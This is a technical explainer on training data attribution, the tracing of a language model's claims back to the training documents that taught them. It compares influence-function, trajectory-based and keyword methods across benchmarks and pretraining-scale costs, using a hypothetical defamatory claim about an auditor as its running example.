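The first three made up most of the disagreement in every neural network that Bae and colleagues tested, including image classifiers and a small language model. They view the formula as a fairly accurate estimate of a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, so they don't regard these three as errors. To define this function, suppose one changed the finished model's parameters to make it worse at predicting one document, while penalising any change in its predictions on the training data and any large move of the parameters. The function gives the resulting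 change in the loss on the claim.

They tested the formula's predictions on five image classifiers, removing one random training example at a time. The predictions' correlation with the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, depending on the network, while their correlation with the answers to the new question ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

I find this result more useful than reassuring.

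Bae and colleagues show that answering the new question can still help identify influential or mislabelled examples. But Ellquist would probably want to know whether the model would call her audits unreliable if nobody had written the blog post, and only retraining the model without the post would test that directly.

Even a perfect estimate of each document's leave-one-out effect can miss the effect of removing several documents together. Park and colleagues explain that nearly all these methods estimate a group's effect by adding up its documents' separate scores. In the invented example, removing either the blog post or its reworded copy raises the loss on the claim by 0.09, which adds up to about 0.17. Removing both raises it by 1.79, ten times as much. Sindlinger and colleagues write that researchers increasingly question the leave-one-out effect itself, partly because of such group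 effects and partly because it is sensitive to chance differences between training runs.

### Following the whole training run

The influence formula uses only the finished model, so it ignores when in training a document was used. This is a drawback for language models, because post-training may have overwritten part of what the model learned from a document in pretraining. Other methods follow the training run, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that they do not require training to have reached a minimum of the loss.

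A document shifts the parameters at the step where the model sees it, and every later step changes that shift. Suppose the step size is 0.1. Along an axis with curvature 6, each later step shrinks the shift to 40% of its previous size, so only 0.01% remains after ten steps. Along an axis with curvature 1, 90% survives each step and 35% survives all ten. If the document were used at every step, the surviving shifts would eventually add up to 1/6 of its gradient on the first axis and all of its gradient on the second. The influence formula gets the same factors by dividing by the curvature, so it describes a run long enough for the total shift to stop changing.

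*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method based on this idea. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints, six in the paper's experiments, instead of a record of every step. It can estimate the shift a pretraining document had caused by the end of pretraining, and then how much of that shift survived post-training. The mathematics also shows that damping roughly imitates a run that was too short for the shifts on flat axes to build up fully.

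*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these simplifications by calculating exactly how the loss on the claim responds to a tiny change in each document's weight. The method starts with the query gradient at the end of training and works backwards. At each step, it reloads the parameters and the batch of documents, and calculates how each document affected the loss through that step. It then calculates how the loss depends on the parameters as they were before the step, and moves to the previous step. A document's score is the sum of its contributions over all the steps.

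MAGIC also holds every random choice in training fixed, such as the starting parameters and the order of the documents. It estimates how one particular model would have behaved, whereas earlier methods estimate how models trained on the same data would behave on average. This suits Ellquist's complaint, which is about a single model.

The method has two main drawbacks. First, each claim takes three to five times as much computation as training the model did, although *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many claims at once. Second, training has to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in a document's weight roughly doubles the effect, and ordinary training often isn't. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could avoid this problem by training for a few hundred steps first and analyzing only the steps after that, but the scores then leave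 out whatever the model learned in those first steps.

SOURCE and MAGIC both need checkpoints from during training. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software library for these methods and recommends using the one closest to MAGIC that the user has the resources to run. But it notes that developers of models such as Llama release only the final parameters, so outsiders can use SOURCE and MAGIC only on further training they do themselves. An outsider who wanted to trace the Llama 3 rant about Kevin Roose back to pretraining would have to use a method like TrackStar or K-FAC, and would still need the training text.

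### Errors that build up during training

Methods that follow the training run introduce their own errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that a major source of error was assuming the wrong training algorithm. Many of these methods assume plain gradient descent, which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Most developers use AdamW, which carries over momentum from earlier steps and rescales the update for each parameter. When Deng and colleagues rewrote the calculation for AdamW, the rank correlation between the estimated and true effects of skipping a document at one step rose from 0.37 to 0.73 for a GPT-2 model. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tried and from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

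Most of the remaining error came from approximating a curved relationship with a straight line at each training step. This error grows with the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and with the number of steps between the document and the end of training. Documents the model saw early in a long run should therefore be the hardest to score accurately.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with MAGIC in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained small models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, and tried to apply MAGIC to a full run of 30,518 steps in a model with 86 million parameters. The gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, or by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed the computer's number format. Capping the gradient kept the scores finite, but their rank correlation with the results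 of retraining was only about 0.2, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

Short stretches of training worked much better. Lee and colleagues followed four windows of 100 steps each in a model with 152 million parameters, and the typical correlation with retraining was between 0.86 and 0.99. In the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 with a window of 400 steps, but they had also changed the number of documents per step, so the window's length may not be the only cause.

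Post-training is usually far shorter than pretraining, so a developer has a better chance of tracing the relevant steps in post-training. A window of 100 steps covers only a very small part of pretraining. To use MAGIC on the claim about Ellquist, the developer would first have to find out roughly when the model learned it. For example, they could prompt each saved checkpoint with a question about what she is known for and look for the point where "unreliable audits" became more likely.

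## How often do the methods find the right documents in controlled tests?

To measure how often a tracing method finds the right documents, researchers need cases where they already know which documents those are. They can invent a fact, write documents that state it, and train a model on them. No other text contains the fact, so the model must have learned it from those documents. Researchers can also take a real fact, delete the sentences that seem to state it from a model's training data, and train a second model on the rest. If the original model can state the fact and the second can't, the original probably learned it from the deleted sentences.

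Planting facts gives the more certain answer, but researchers usually do it in a short round of extra training on a finished model, often with many passes over the same documents. This differs from pretraining, where a real page about a person is one of billions. Filtering can test pretraining but can miss sentences that express the fact in an unexpected way.

In several of these tests, BM25 finds more of the documents that state a fact than influence methods do. But when researchers delete each method's top-ranked documents and retrain the model, deleting the influence methods' documents often changes the model's answers more.

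### The first benchmark

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues built the first benchmark for fact tracing in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They started with encyclopedia sentences labeled with the facts each one expresses, and looked for facts that a pretrained model could not produce. They trained the model to fill in a name blanked out of sentences stating those facts. The dataset, FTRACE-TREX, has 1.56 million training examples and 31,479 test questions. Each question has 83 true sources on average, counting a sentence again each time a different name is blanked out.

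Computing gradients for every example would have taken too long, so each method ranked a small candidate set that always included the true sources. This makes the test easier than investigating a real complaint, where the source may not be among the documents available to search.

BM25 still beat both TracIn and a search based on the model's internal representations, even after Akyürek and colleagues had tuned both. They give two possible reasons. The questions shared a lot of wording with their sources, which favours keyword search. The model may also have partly known many of the facts beforehand, which they call saturation. It would then have learned little from the labelled sentences, and an influence method would be correct to give them low scores.

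A second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, uses invented entities with several spellings each, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". The influence and representation methods were much more competitive with BM25 on this dataset, especially when the wording varied.

*FASTTRACK* (2024) examined individual failures and found that TracIn tended to return sentences with the same blanked-out word as the question, probably because they produce similar gradients. For a claim that a person is "unreliable", with that word blanked out, such a method might return pages about unreliable trains.

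### A benchmark where BM25 lost

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tried to remove the advantage BM25 gets from shared wording. They chose 20 common answers and replaced each with a wrong answer in half of its training examples. One altered example gives Canada as the origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese. A model trained on such examples might also answer that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada instead of Italy. The tracing method has to find the altered examples that led to this mistake.

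The table compares BM25 with gradient similarity on this test and on a small version of the older FTRACE data. Recall@50 is the share of true sources that appear in the top 50 results.

| Model | BM25, altered facts | Gradient similarity, altered facts | BM25, FTRACE | Gradient similarity, FTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
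| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.26 |

The best-performing method depends on how much wording the question shares with its sources. Most complaints about a named person are probably closer to FTRACE in this respect, because a page that criticises Mara Ellquist will usually contain her name. The altered examples are more like the unrelated person's biography that TrackStar ranked first for Alemayehu Shumye, since they affect the answer without mentioning the person in question.

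Jiao and colleagues also deleted the ten examples each method ranked highest for each altered answer, then retrained the models. They used test questions to which the original model had always given the altered answer. The retrained 8-billion-parameter Llama gave the altered answer 27% of the time when the deleted examples were those ranked highest by BM25, and 1% of the time when they were those ranked highest by gradient similarity. They don't report results for a model retrained with nothing deleted, so retraining itself may account for some of the drop, but the difference between the methods is large.

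In the same check on FTRACE, a gradient method called LESS was much worse than BM25 at finding documents that state the facts, but better at finding documents the model relied on. LESS found only 4% of the true sources for the 8-billion-parameter model, while BM25 found 87%. But the model answered only 29% of the questions correctly after retraining without the documents LESS chose, compared with 39% after retraining without BM25's choices.

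### Filtering real facts out of pretraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence methods on pretraining data. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained a second model on the same corpus after filtering out the sentences with the property they wanted to trace. They checked whether gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC ranked the removed sentences highly for the first model.

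For facts, the researchers used 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, and 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each test fact linked two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. The model had to pick from 5 to 60 candidate answers, and the researchers counted a fact as known only if the right answer came first under three wordings. They kept facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the corpus, which left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

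For every fact the first model knew, the researchers removed all the sentences they could find that contained both names. They also removed sentences containing only one of the names, unless that name was mentioned at least 30,000 times. This lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points on Common Corpus, from 18.8%, and by 3.2 points on Wikipedia, from 20.5%.

These drops are small because losses and gains partly cancelled out. The full Wikipedia model got about 660 facts right, and the filtered model got 261 of those wrong. But the filtered model also got some facts right that the full model had missed. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw made the model less likely to name Warsaw instead of Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

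Even so, the filtered models gave the right answer for about 400 facts, though their training data lacked the sentences most likely to state them. The filter may have missed some names, or the models may have produced the answers from related facts. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance differences between runs probably explain some of the changes too. They limited the rest of the analysis to facts that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, which left 52 on Common Corpus and 261 on Wikipedia.

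For each of these facts, the methods ranked five million randomly chosen sentences together with the sentences the filter had removed for that fact. Precision@10, the share of the top ten sentences that contained both names, reached at most 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. That is far better than chance, because very few of the five million sentences contain both names, but only about three sentences in a typical top ten could state the fact.

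TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. The researchers also tested grammatical patterns, and K-FAC did best on those. The best methods reached 86% precision for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for ones like "The boy hurt himself".

These figures come from a ranking that subtracts each sentence's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. Under this ranking, BM25 did worse on facts than the best influence method, because the words shared by the right and wrong versions cancel out, leaving only the answers, such as "France" and "Germany". BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the right answer alone. The influence methods' rankings for facts changed little, which is useful because a real claim may have no obvious alternative to compare it with.

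With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 19% of the top ten sentences named both entities in the fact, and 66% named only one. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, such a sentence might mention Paris but nothing else relevant. Some of the remaining sentences named neither entity but had the right relation, such as a sentence about the capital of another country.

Not all of these should count as errors. A sentence that mentions only Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer in general, just as the neutral biography of Ellquist makes "audits" more likely after her name. The test for a hit was also stricter than the filter, so a sentence with one rare name could be among those the researchers removed and still count as a miss. They did not retrain the model without the sentences K-FAC chose, so it is unclear how many of the single-name sentences contributed.

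### More documents per fact

A claim about a person often appears on many pages, which can make each page harder to find. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with planted facts, using a benchmark called CATT that changes one property of the training data at a time.

In the first of its two tasks, each fact is an invented function that always returns the same value. The names of the functions and values are tokens that the model had never seen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote between 1 and 50 documents about each function, in styles ranging from a tutorial to a cheat sheet. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on documents about 50 functions. The test questions used a phrase that did not appear in any of these documents.

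The table gives Recall@N, where N is the number of documents per fact. If a fact has ten documents, Recall@10 is the share of those ten that appear in the top ten results. A random ranking would score 0.02.

| Documents per fact | TRAK | EK-FAC | TrackStar | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
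| 50 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

TRAK went from finding most of the documents to almost none, while EK-FAC lost about a third of its recall. Part of TRAK's decline came from compressing the gradients, usually to 4,000 numbers. With 126,976 numbers, its recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51.

Yu and colleagues kept the length of training roughly constant, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact but only four times when there were 50. Some of the decline may therefore come from each document having less effect on the model.

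They also added distractors, short texts that copied the question's form and ended in the right value but were about a different function. A comparable text for Ellquist would be "Known for unreliable audits" in an article about someone else. With as many distractors as real documents, TRAK's recall fell to almost zero and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06, while BM25's averaged 0.96.

BM25 did so well because every function had a unique name, which helps it in the same way as an unusual surname.

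The second task used invented rules for sorting objects, such as sending a suitcase with a red strap to one queue and all other suitcases to another. The questions described new combinations of features and used new words for the objects. No gradient method had a recall above 0.32 at any number of documents. BM25 again scored 1.00, because questions and documents still shared the words for the features.

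### How evidence gets diluted

Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results to two main causes. The first, which they call dilution, is that the usual influence score averages contributions from every token in a document, although only a few tokens may carry the relevant evidence. For example, a blog post about Ellquist might contain three words about her unreliable audits and several hundred about city politics.

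The second cause is the usual cross-entropy loss, −ln p for a token with probability p. Its gradient becomes very small when the model is confident in the token, which is a problem if the model has learned the important words well.

Yu and colleagues replaced it with the negative log-odds, −ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a tiny change in the parameters raises p by d. The cross-entropy falls by d / p, while the negative log-odds falls by d / (p × (1 − p)). The first is the second multiplied by 1 − p, and the same holds for the gradients:

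cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient

If a word's probability p is 0.98, the factor is 0.02, so the cross-entropy gradient is one fiftieth of the log-odds gradient. For a word with a probability of 0.30, the factor is 0.70. If the two words had log-odds gradients of the same size, the second would count 35 times as much under cross-entropy, even if it had nothing to do with the claim.

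The small gradient correctly shows that another training step on a well-learned word would hardly change the model. But the document may still have had a large effect when the model first learned from it.

To deal with dilution, the researchers averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Suppose three of the 150 tokens in a blog post score 10 and the rest score 0, while each of the 12 tokens in a photo caption scores 0.5. Averaging all tokens gives 0.2 for the post and 0.5 for the caption, so the caption ranks first. Averaging the top ten gives 3 for the post and still 0.5 for the caption, so the post ranks first.

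The two changes work best together. In one test with 50 documents per fact and distractors, the simplest gradient method had a recall of 0.01. Scoring only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across all the tasks, the combination improved the average recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

Keeping only some of the tokens improved recall, but the methods still missed many of the right documents. EK-FAC's average recall on the sorting rules rose from 0.19 to 0.55, and TrackStar's recall with distractors rose from 0.03 to 0.13. Someone also has to choose how many tokens to keep, and in a real case they have no known sources to check that choice against.

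The models in these tests were unusual as well. Training on the invented facts damaged their general knowledge. On a broad exam, the scores of the three models the researchers checked fell from 49.5% to between 20% and 34%. The training also made the models assign very high probabilities to the facts. A large model trained on a few pages about Ellquist would probably assign lower probabilities to their wording, so changing the loss might help less. At a probability of 6%, for example, the factor 1 − p is 0.94, and the two gradients are almost the same.

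### Deleting the documents and retraining

Yu and colleagues then returned to the real facts in FTRACE-TREX to check whether the higher-ranked documents affected the model. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on the full dataset and chose 50 facts that it had learned. These facts had 11,522 labelled sources in total. They used each method to select the same number of training examples to delete, then retrained the model several times without those examples. Models retrained with nothing deleted got 86% of the 50 facts right on average.

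| Deleted examples | Share of labelled sources deleted | Drop on the 50 facts (points) | Drop on similar facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled sources | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 12 |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 | 14 |

Deleting every labelled source lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Deleting the examples EK-FAC chose under the new scoring lowered it by 46 points, although they included barely a quarter of the labelled sources. Most of the improvement came from changing the loss. Scoring only the top ten tokens made little difference here, perhaps because the training examples were single sentences.

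The last column helps explain the result. "Similar facts" are other facts about the same relation, such as other people's places of birth. Deleting the examples the influence methods chose also lowered the model's scores on these facts, while its scores on facts about other relations changed by at most 4 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that some of the highest-ranked examples teach the model what answers to a type of question usually look like. For instance, a model could learn from many other biographies which cities are common birthplaces, and then need very little evidence to pick the right one for a particular person.

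The recall figures for BM25 are the ones that matter if Ellquist wants to know who called her audits unreliable. The retraining results matter more to a developer who wants to stop the model from generating that claim, but deleting the highest-ranked documents could also make the model less accurate about other auditors.

### Disagreement between methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) measured how much 12 methods agree with one another. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, and shared words. The researchers trained seven models on five datasets each and had every method score 1,000 random training documents for each combination of model and dataset.

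Methods from different families mostly ranked documents differently, and the rankings from gradient methods and embedding search were almost uncorrelated. Even within the gradient family, adding a curvature correction produced a ranking almost uncorrelated with the original.

In an easier test, the researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for pairs of methods from the same family. Across families, only word-based and embedding methods predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy.

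This weakens the case for using keyword search as a less computationally demanding substitute for influence estimation, or for narrowing down the documents before estimating influence. The keyword search would discard a contributing source that shares few words with the claim. It also weakens the assumption behind OLMoTrace that documents sharing wording with an answer are likely to have influenced it. However, the study had no known sources to check the results against, so it can't establish which method is right when two disagree. They may also disagree because they measure different things.

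Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. For example, a company could run several methods on a complaint from Ellquist and show her only the list that leaves out the documents it was most at fault for using. She would need to know which other methods the company had tried and what they found.

### Short facts and longer statements

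None of these tests uses long evaluative statements about real people. Some include facts about real people, but the answer is usually a single name or word, and in CATT it is always a single token. A sentence such as "Her audits are often unreliable and have drawn criticism from colleagues" contains several claims, and different documents could have contributed to each.

The closest test is another part of DATE-LM, which uses longer texts and concerns harmful content. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and trained models on the mixture. The methods had to find the unsafe conversations by comparing the training data with a few known examples. The score is 1 if every unsafe conversation ranks above all the harmless ones, and about 0.01 for a random ranking.

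LESS's average score for Pythia 1B fell from 0.70 to 0.52 when the researchers added conversations in which the assistant refused a similar request. A favourable profile of Ellquist that rejects the criticism of her audits could cause similar confusion.

The score fell much further when the researchers replaced the known examples with unsafe answers that the model had written. LESS dropped from 0.72 to 0.006 on one dataset and from 1.00 to 0.002 on another, and both of the lower scores were no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the model's own answers produce noisy gradients. Ellquist's complaint would also start from an answer that the model wrote.

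## Do the methods work on the full training data of a large model?

The controlled tests mostly used small models and searched a few million documents at most. A commercial model that calls Mara Ellquist's audits unreliable may have been trained on billions. A well-funded developer can now afford to run an influence method over that much text, but it is much less certain that the resulting list of documents would be right. The usual ways of reducing the cost can fail badly for people mentioned in only a few documents.

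### What a full trace costs

Before looking up a claim, the developer has to fit the curvature, compute a gradient for every document and store the results. Fitting the curvature usually takes relatively little compute, because a sample of the corpus is enough. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used 100,000 documents for models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Computing the gradients takes much longer, because it requires a forward and a backward pass through the model for each document, which is roughly as much compute as training on that document once.

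Storing the gradients uncompressed is infeasible, since a single document's gradient for OLMo 2 7B takes up 13 GB. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, shrink it to 58 KB. Their method corrects the gradient for curvature and reduces it to about 459,000 numbers, chosen to capture the directions in which gradients vary most. It then stores only the sign of each number, plus one typical magnitude for each part of the network.

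With documents of about 500 tokens, a trillion tokens make two billion documents. On one Nvidia B200, a high-end AI chip, each document takes 0.0999 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model:

2 billion × 0.0999 seconds ≈ 200 million seconds ≈ 55,500 GPU-hours

A GPU-hour is an hour of work by one chip. The table extends this estimate to storage and to a larger model.

| | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B |
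|---|---|---|
| Time per document | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 seconds |
| GPU-hours for a trillion tokens | 55,500 | 137,000 |
| Storage, uncompressed | 26 million TB | 125 million TB |
| Storage, compressed | 116 TB | 231 TB |

A thousand chips would finish the job for the smaller model in a little over two days. If renting a chip cost $5 an hour, the bill would be about $280,000.

These numbers are rough because Heo and colleagues timed the gradient step on only 40 documents per model, and the totals leave out fitting the curvature. But measurements in *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) give a similar result. Processing 2.2 million training examples for Olmo 3 7B, each cut off at 1,024 tokens, took about 68 hours on one H200, an older chip. At that speed, a trillion tokens would take about 30,000 GPU-hours if every example were 1,024 tokens long, and more if some were shorter.

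Looking up claims takes time too. Li and colleagues compared 1,000 model answers with all 2.2 million stored examples in 36 seconds to 8 minutes, depending on how much they had compressed the gradients. At that rate, the same comparison across a trillion tokens would take roughly 4 to 58 hours on one chip, though a developer could split the work among many chips. OLMoTrace's text search takes seconds.

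A developer with only a few claims to trace can avoid storing the documents' gradients. The software library from Quirke and colleagues can compute a document's gradient, compare it with the claims and then discard it, but each new complaint then requires another pass through the corpus. Ruis and colleagues say that ranking all the pretraining data for a single question in this way takes about as much computation as pretraining itself. They therefore processed their questions together, but could fit only about 80 in memory.

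### What compression does to accuracy

The methods that scale best tend to be the least accurate. Quirke and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times to test how well four methods predict the effect of changing the training data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. They consider TrackStar, which compresses gradients before storing them, the best suited to large training sets.

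Li and colleagues measured the trade-off on a small GPT-2 model trained on 119 million tokens. EK-FAC without compressed document gradients reached a correlation of 0.39 but took 20 hours to process a batch of 487 test passages. Their method reached 0.34 in about five minutes with 511 GiB of stored gradients. With 4 GiB, it took three seconds but reached only 0.14. At the 511 GiB setting, storing gradients for a trillion tokens would take about 4,600 TB, even for this small model.

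In a GPT-2 test by Heo and colleagues, the newer compression method predicted retraining results better with 96 KB per passage than its competitors, including the method from Li and colleagues, did with 1,536 KB. Retraining was impractical for models with a billion or more parameters, so the researchers instead checked whether the compressed scores ranked 1,000 conversations in the same order as uncompressed EK-FAC. This is reasonable evidence that compression preserves most of the ranking, but EK-FAC's ranking may itself be wrong.

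Picking the right document out of two billion is also much harder than picking it out of 1,000. If only one irrelevant document in a million scored higher than the blog post about Ellquist, 2,000 of them would rank above it.

Chang and colleagues tested TRAK on encyclopedia sentences and found that the number of candidates can greatly affect its score. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question a score of 1 if a sentence stating the fact comes first, 1/2 if the first such sentence comes second, and so on, then averages the scores. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 distractors per question, but 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences. Most of the problem came from details of the method that TrackStar changes, such as not normalising the gradients, but the test with 300 distractors had not revealed it.

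### The largest runs

Researchers first applied influence functions to language models of this size in 2023. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* covers four models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. It traces answers from an AI assistant built on a still larger model, which would have taken too much computation to analyse. According to the paper, influence patterns change considerably with model size, so its conclusions may not apply to the assistant. The paper also covers only pretraining, so it can help explain how the model became able to give an answer, but not why the finished assistant gave it.

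Ruis and colleagues studied the 7-billion and 35-billion-parameter versions of Command R, Cohere's commercial model family. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which gave them access to the pretraining data. For each model, they scored a sample of five million documents (2.5 billion tokens) for influence on its answers to 40 factual questions, half of which it answered correctly. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the right answer, using another model to help and checking its findings by hand. They found the answer for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one.

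The lower figure may be due to the questions rather than the model's size. To find questions that the larger model got wrong, the researchers had to choose more obscure ones, such as when the Beinecke Library opened, and some of the answers may not have been in the sample. Questions about a city auditor would be even more obscure.

Chang and colleagues scored the whole corpus of 160 billion tokens for 5,415 factual questions. The stored gradients took up 87 TB, so at the same rate a trillion tokens would take about 540 TB.

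The table compares TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, an embedding model from Google. Recall@10 here means the share of facts stated in at least one of the top ten passages retrieved for them. The last column shows how much one extra training step on a retrieved passage raised the probability of the right answer, averaged over the top ten.

| Method | Recall@10 | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
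| BM25 | 0.845 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.826 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.515 | 2.11% |

Keyword search is therefore still better at finding supporting sources on a full pretraining corpus, and influence methods are still better at finding text that changes the prediction. The recall figures are approximate because another model judged whether each passage stated the fact. When the researchers checked its judgements by hand, about one in eight was wrong. The probability column measures what the finished model learns from a passage, which may differ from what it learned from that passage during pretraining.

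More of TrackStar's results were passages that supported the claim as the models grew and trained for longer. This is encouraging for larger models, but some of the top results were still useless. The top passage for the fact that Cadillac originated in Detroit was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers, which are closer to Ellquist's problem. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the answer, often because the answer was defensible. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor, but the test's listed answer was "comedian". Many of the other top passages matched only part of a name, as with Alemayehu Shumye.

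Later runs have used larger models or newer methods, but not always more data. Li and colleagues traced answers from Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to 3.8 million post-training examples. They cut each example off at 512 tokens, so the set contains at most two billion tokens. In their abstract, they call the method practical "at frontier scale", but they acknowledge that nobody has validated it on full pretraining data. The method would already be useful if the judgement about Ellquist had entered the model during post-training.

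*STRIDE* (2026) tests the methods on pretraining, with models of up to 1.38 billion parameters trained on 18.2 billion tokens. The researchers compared the methods' scores with the results of retraining on different subsets of the data. For the largest model, TracIn's correlation with the retraining results was only 0.11. Two other methods were too slow to finish, so the researchers extrapolated their running times.

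Checking a trace can take a lot of computation even when the trace itself is feasible. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU-hours to validate its results by retraining. Retraining a large commercial model even once would mean repeating the most expensive part of its development.

### Scoring only a sample

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to score only a sample of the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues did this because scoring even their fairly small corpora in full took too much computation. They knew which sentences stated each fact and could add them to the sample, but someone investigating a real complaint can't do this.

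Suppose a corpus has two billion documents, six of which mention Ellquist, and a developer scores five million documents chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes the critical blog post is 0.25%, and the chance that it includes any of the six is about 1.5%. The developer would have to score half the corpus to have an even chance of including the blog post. If a politician appears in 100,000 documents, the same sample would include about 250 of them, probably enough to show what sort of coverage shaped the model's claims about her.

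Ruis and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their results. The influence of the highest-ranked documents varied more across factual questions than across mathematical ones. They concluded that whether a sample contains a highly influential document depends more on chance for factual questions. A method will still return a top ten when all the real sources are missing from the sample, and the ranking may not show that they are missing.

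### Filtering by keyword first

A developer can also use keyword search to select documents and compute influence scores only for those. If the search returned 100,000 documents, computing their gradients for OLMo 2 7B would take less than three hours on one chip. The developer would still need to fit the curvature, but only once per model.

Searching for the name first works much better than sampling when the person has an unusual name. A search for "Ellquist" would keep all six documents, and the influence method would only have to rank them. Errors in the scores also matter less with six candidates than with two billion.

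But the filter would remove contributing sources that don't contain her name, such as an article that calls her only "the city's auditor" or a page about somebody else. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the model correctly placed the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, and the passage that TrackStar ranked first was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Such partial matches were more common for rarer facts, so a model's claims about little-known people may depend especially heavily on text about somebody else.

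Keyword filtering is probably still the best option for Ellquist, because most documents that criticise her will contain her name. The developer should describe the result as a ranking of only the documents that name her, because other documents may also have contributed to the claim.

### Using a small model as a stand-in

Computing gradients takes more computation for larger models, so a developer could use a smaller model trained on the same data. This sometimes works well. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a 160-million-parameter model to find the words in a corpus that made it produce toxic text. Suppressing the influence of the same words also made models with up to a billion parameters much less toxic.

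But toxic language appears all over a web corpus, so even a small model learns it, whereas a small model may never learn a fact about one auditor. Chang and colleagues tested three models trained on the same text on their full set of factual questions. The model with 154 million parameters answered 16.3% correctly, compared with 28.0% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 32.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

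If the small model has not learned the claim that Ellquist is "known for unreliable audits", a developer can still compute the gradient of that sentence, but the scores would mostly indicate which documents could teach the small model the claim. The large model may have learned it from other documents. Before using the small model as a stand-in, the developer should at least check that it also makes the claim.

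### Who can run a trace

A full trace requires the model's parameters and training data, and methods such as MAGIC also need a record of the training run. Most commercial developers publish none of these. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines what outsiders can do without full access. It considers outsiders who know the general type of network, who can ask the model questions, who have both kinds of access, and who have neither.

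Their main solution is again a stand-in. The outsider trains a model of the same type on the same data, guessing details such as the number of layers, and uses it to compute influence scores. If the outsider can query the original model, they can also train the stand-in to imitate its answers. Stand-ins of the right type gave scores similar to the original's even when they differed in size, but those of the wrong type failed to, even after training to imitate the original.

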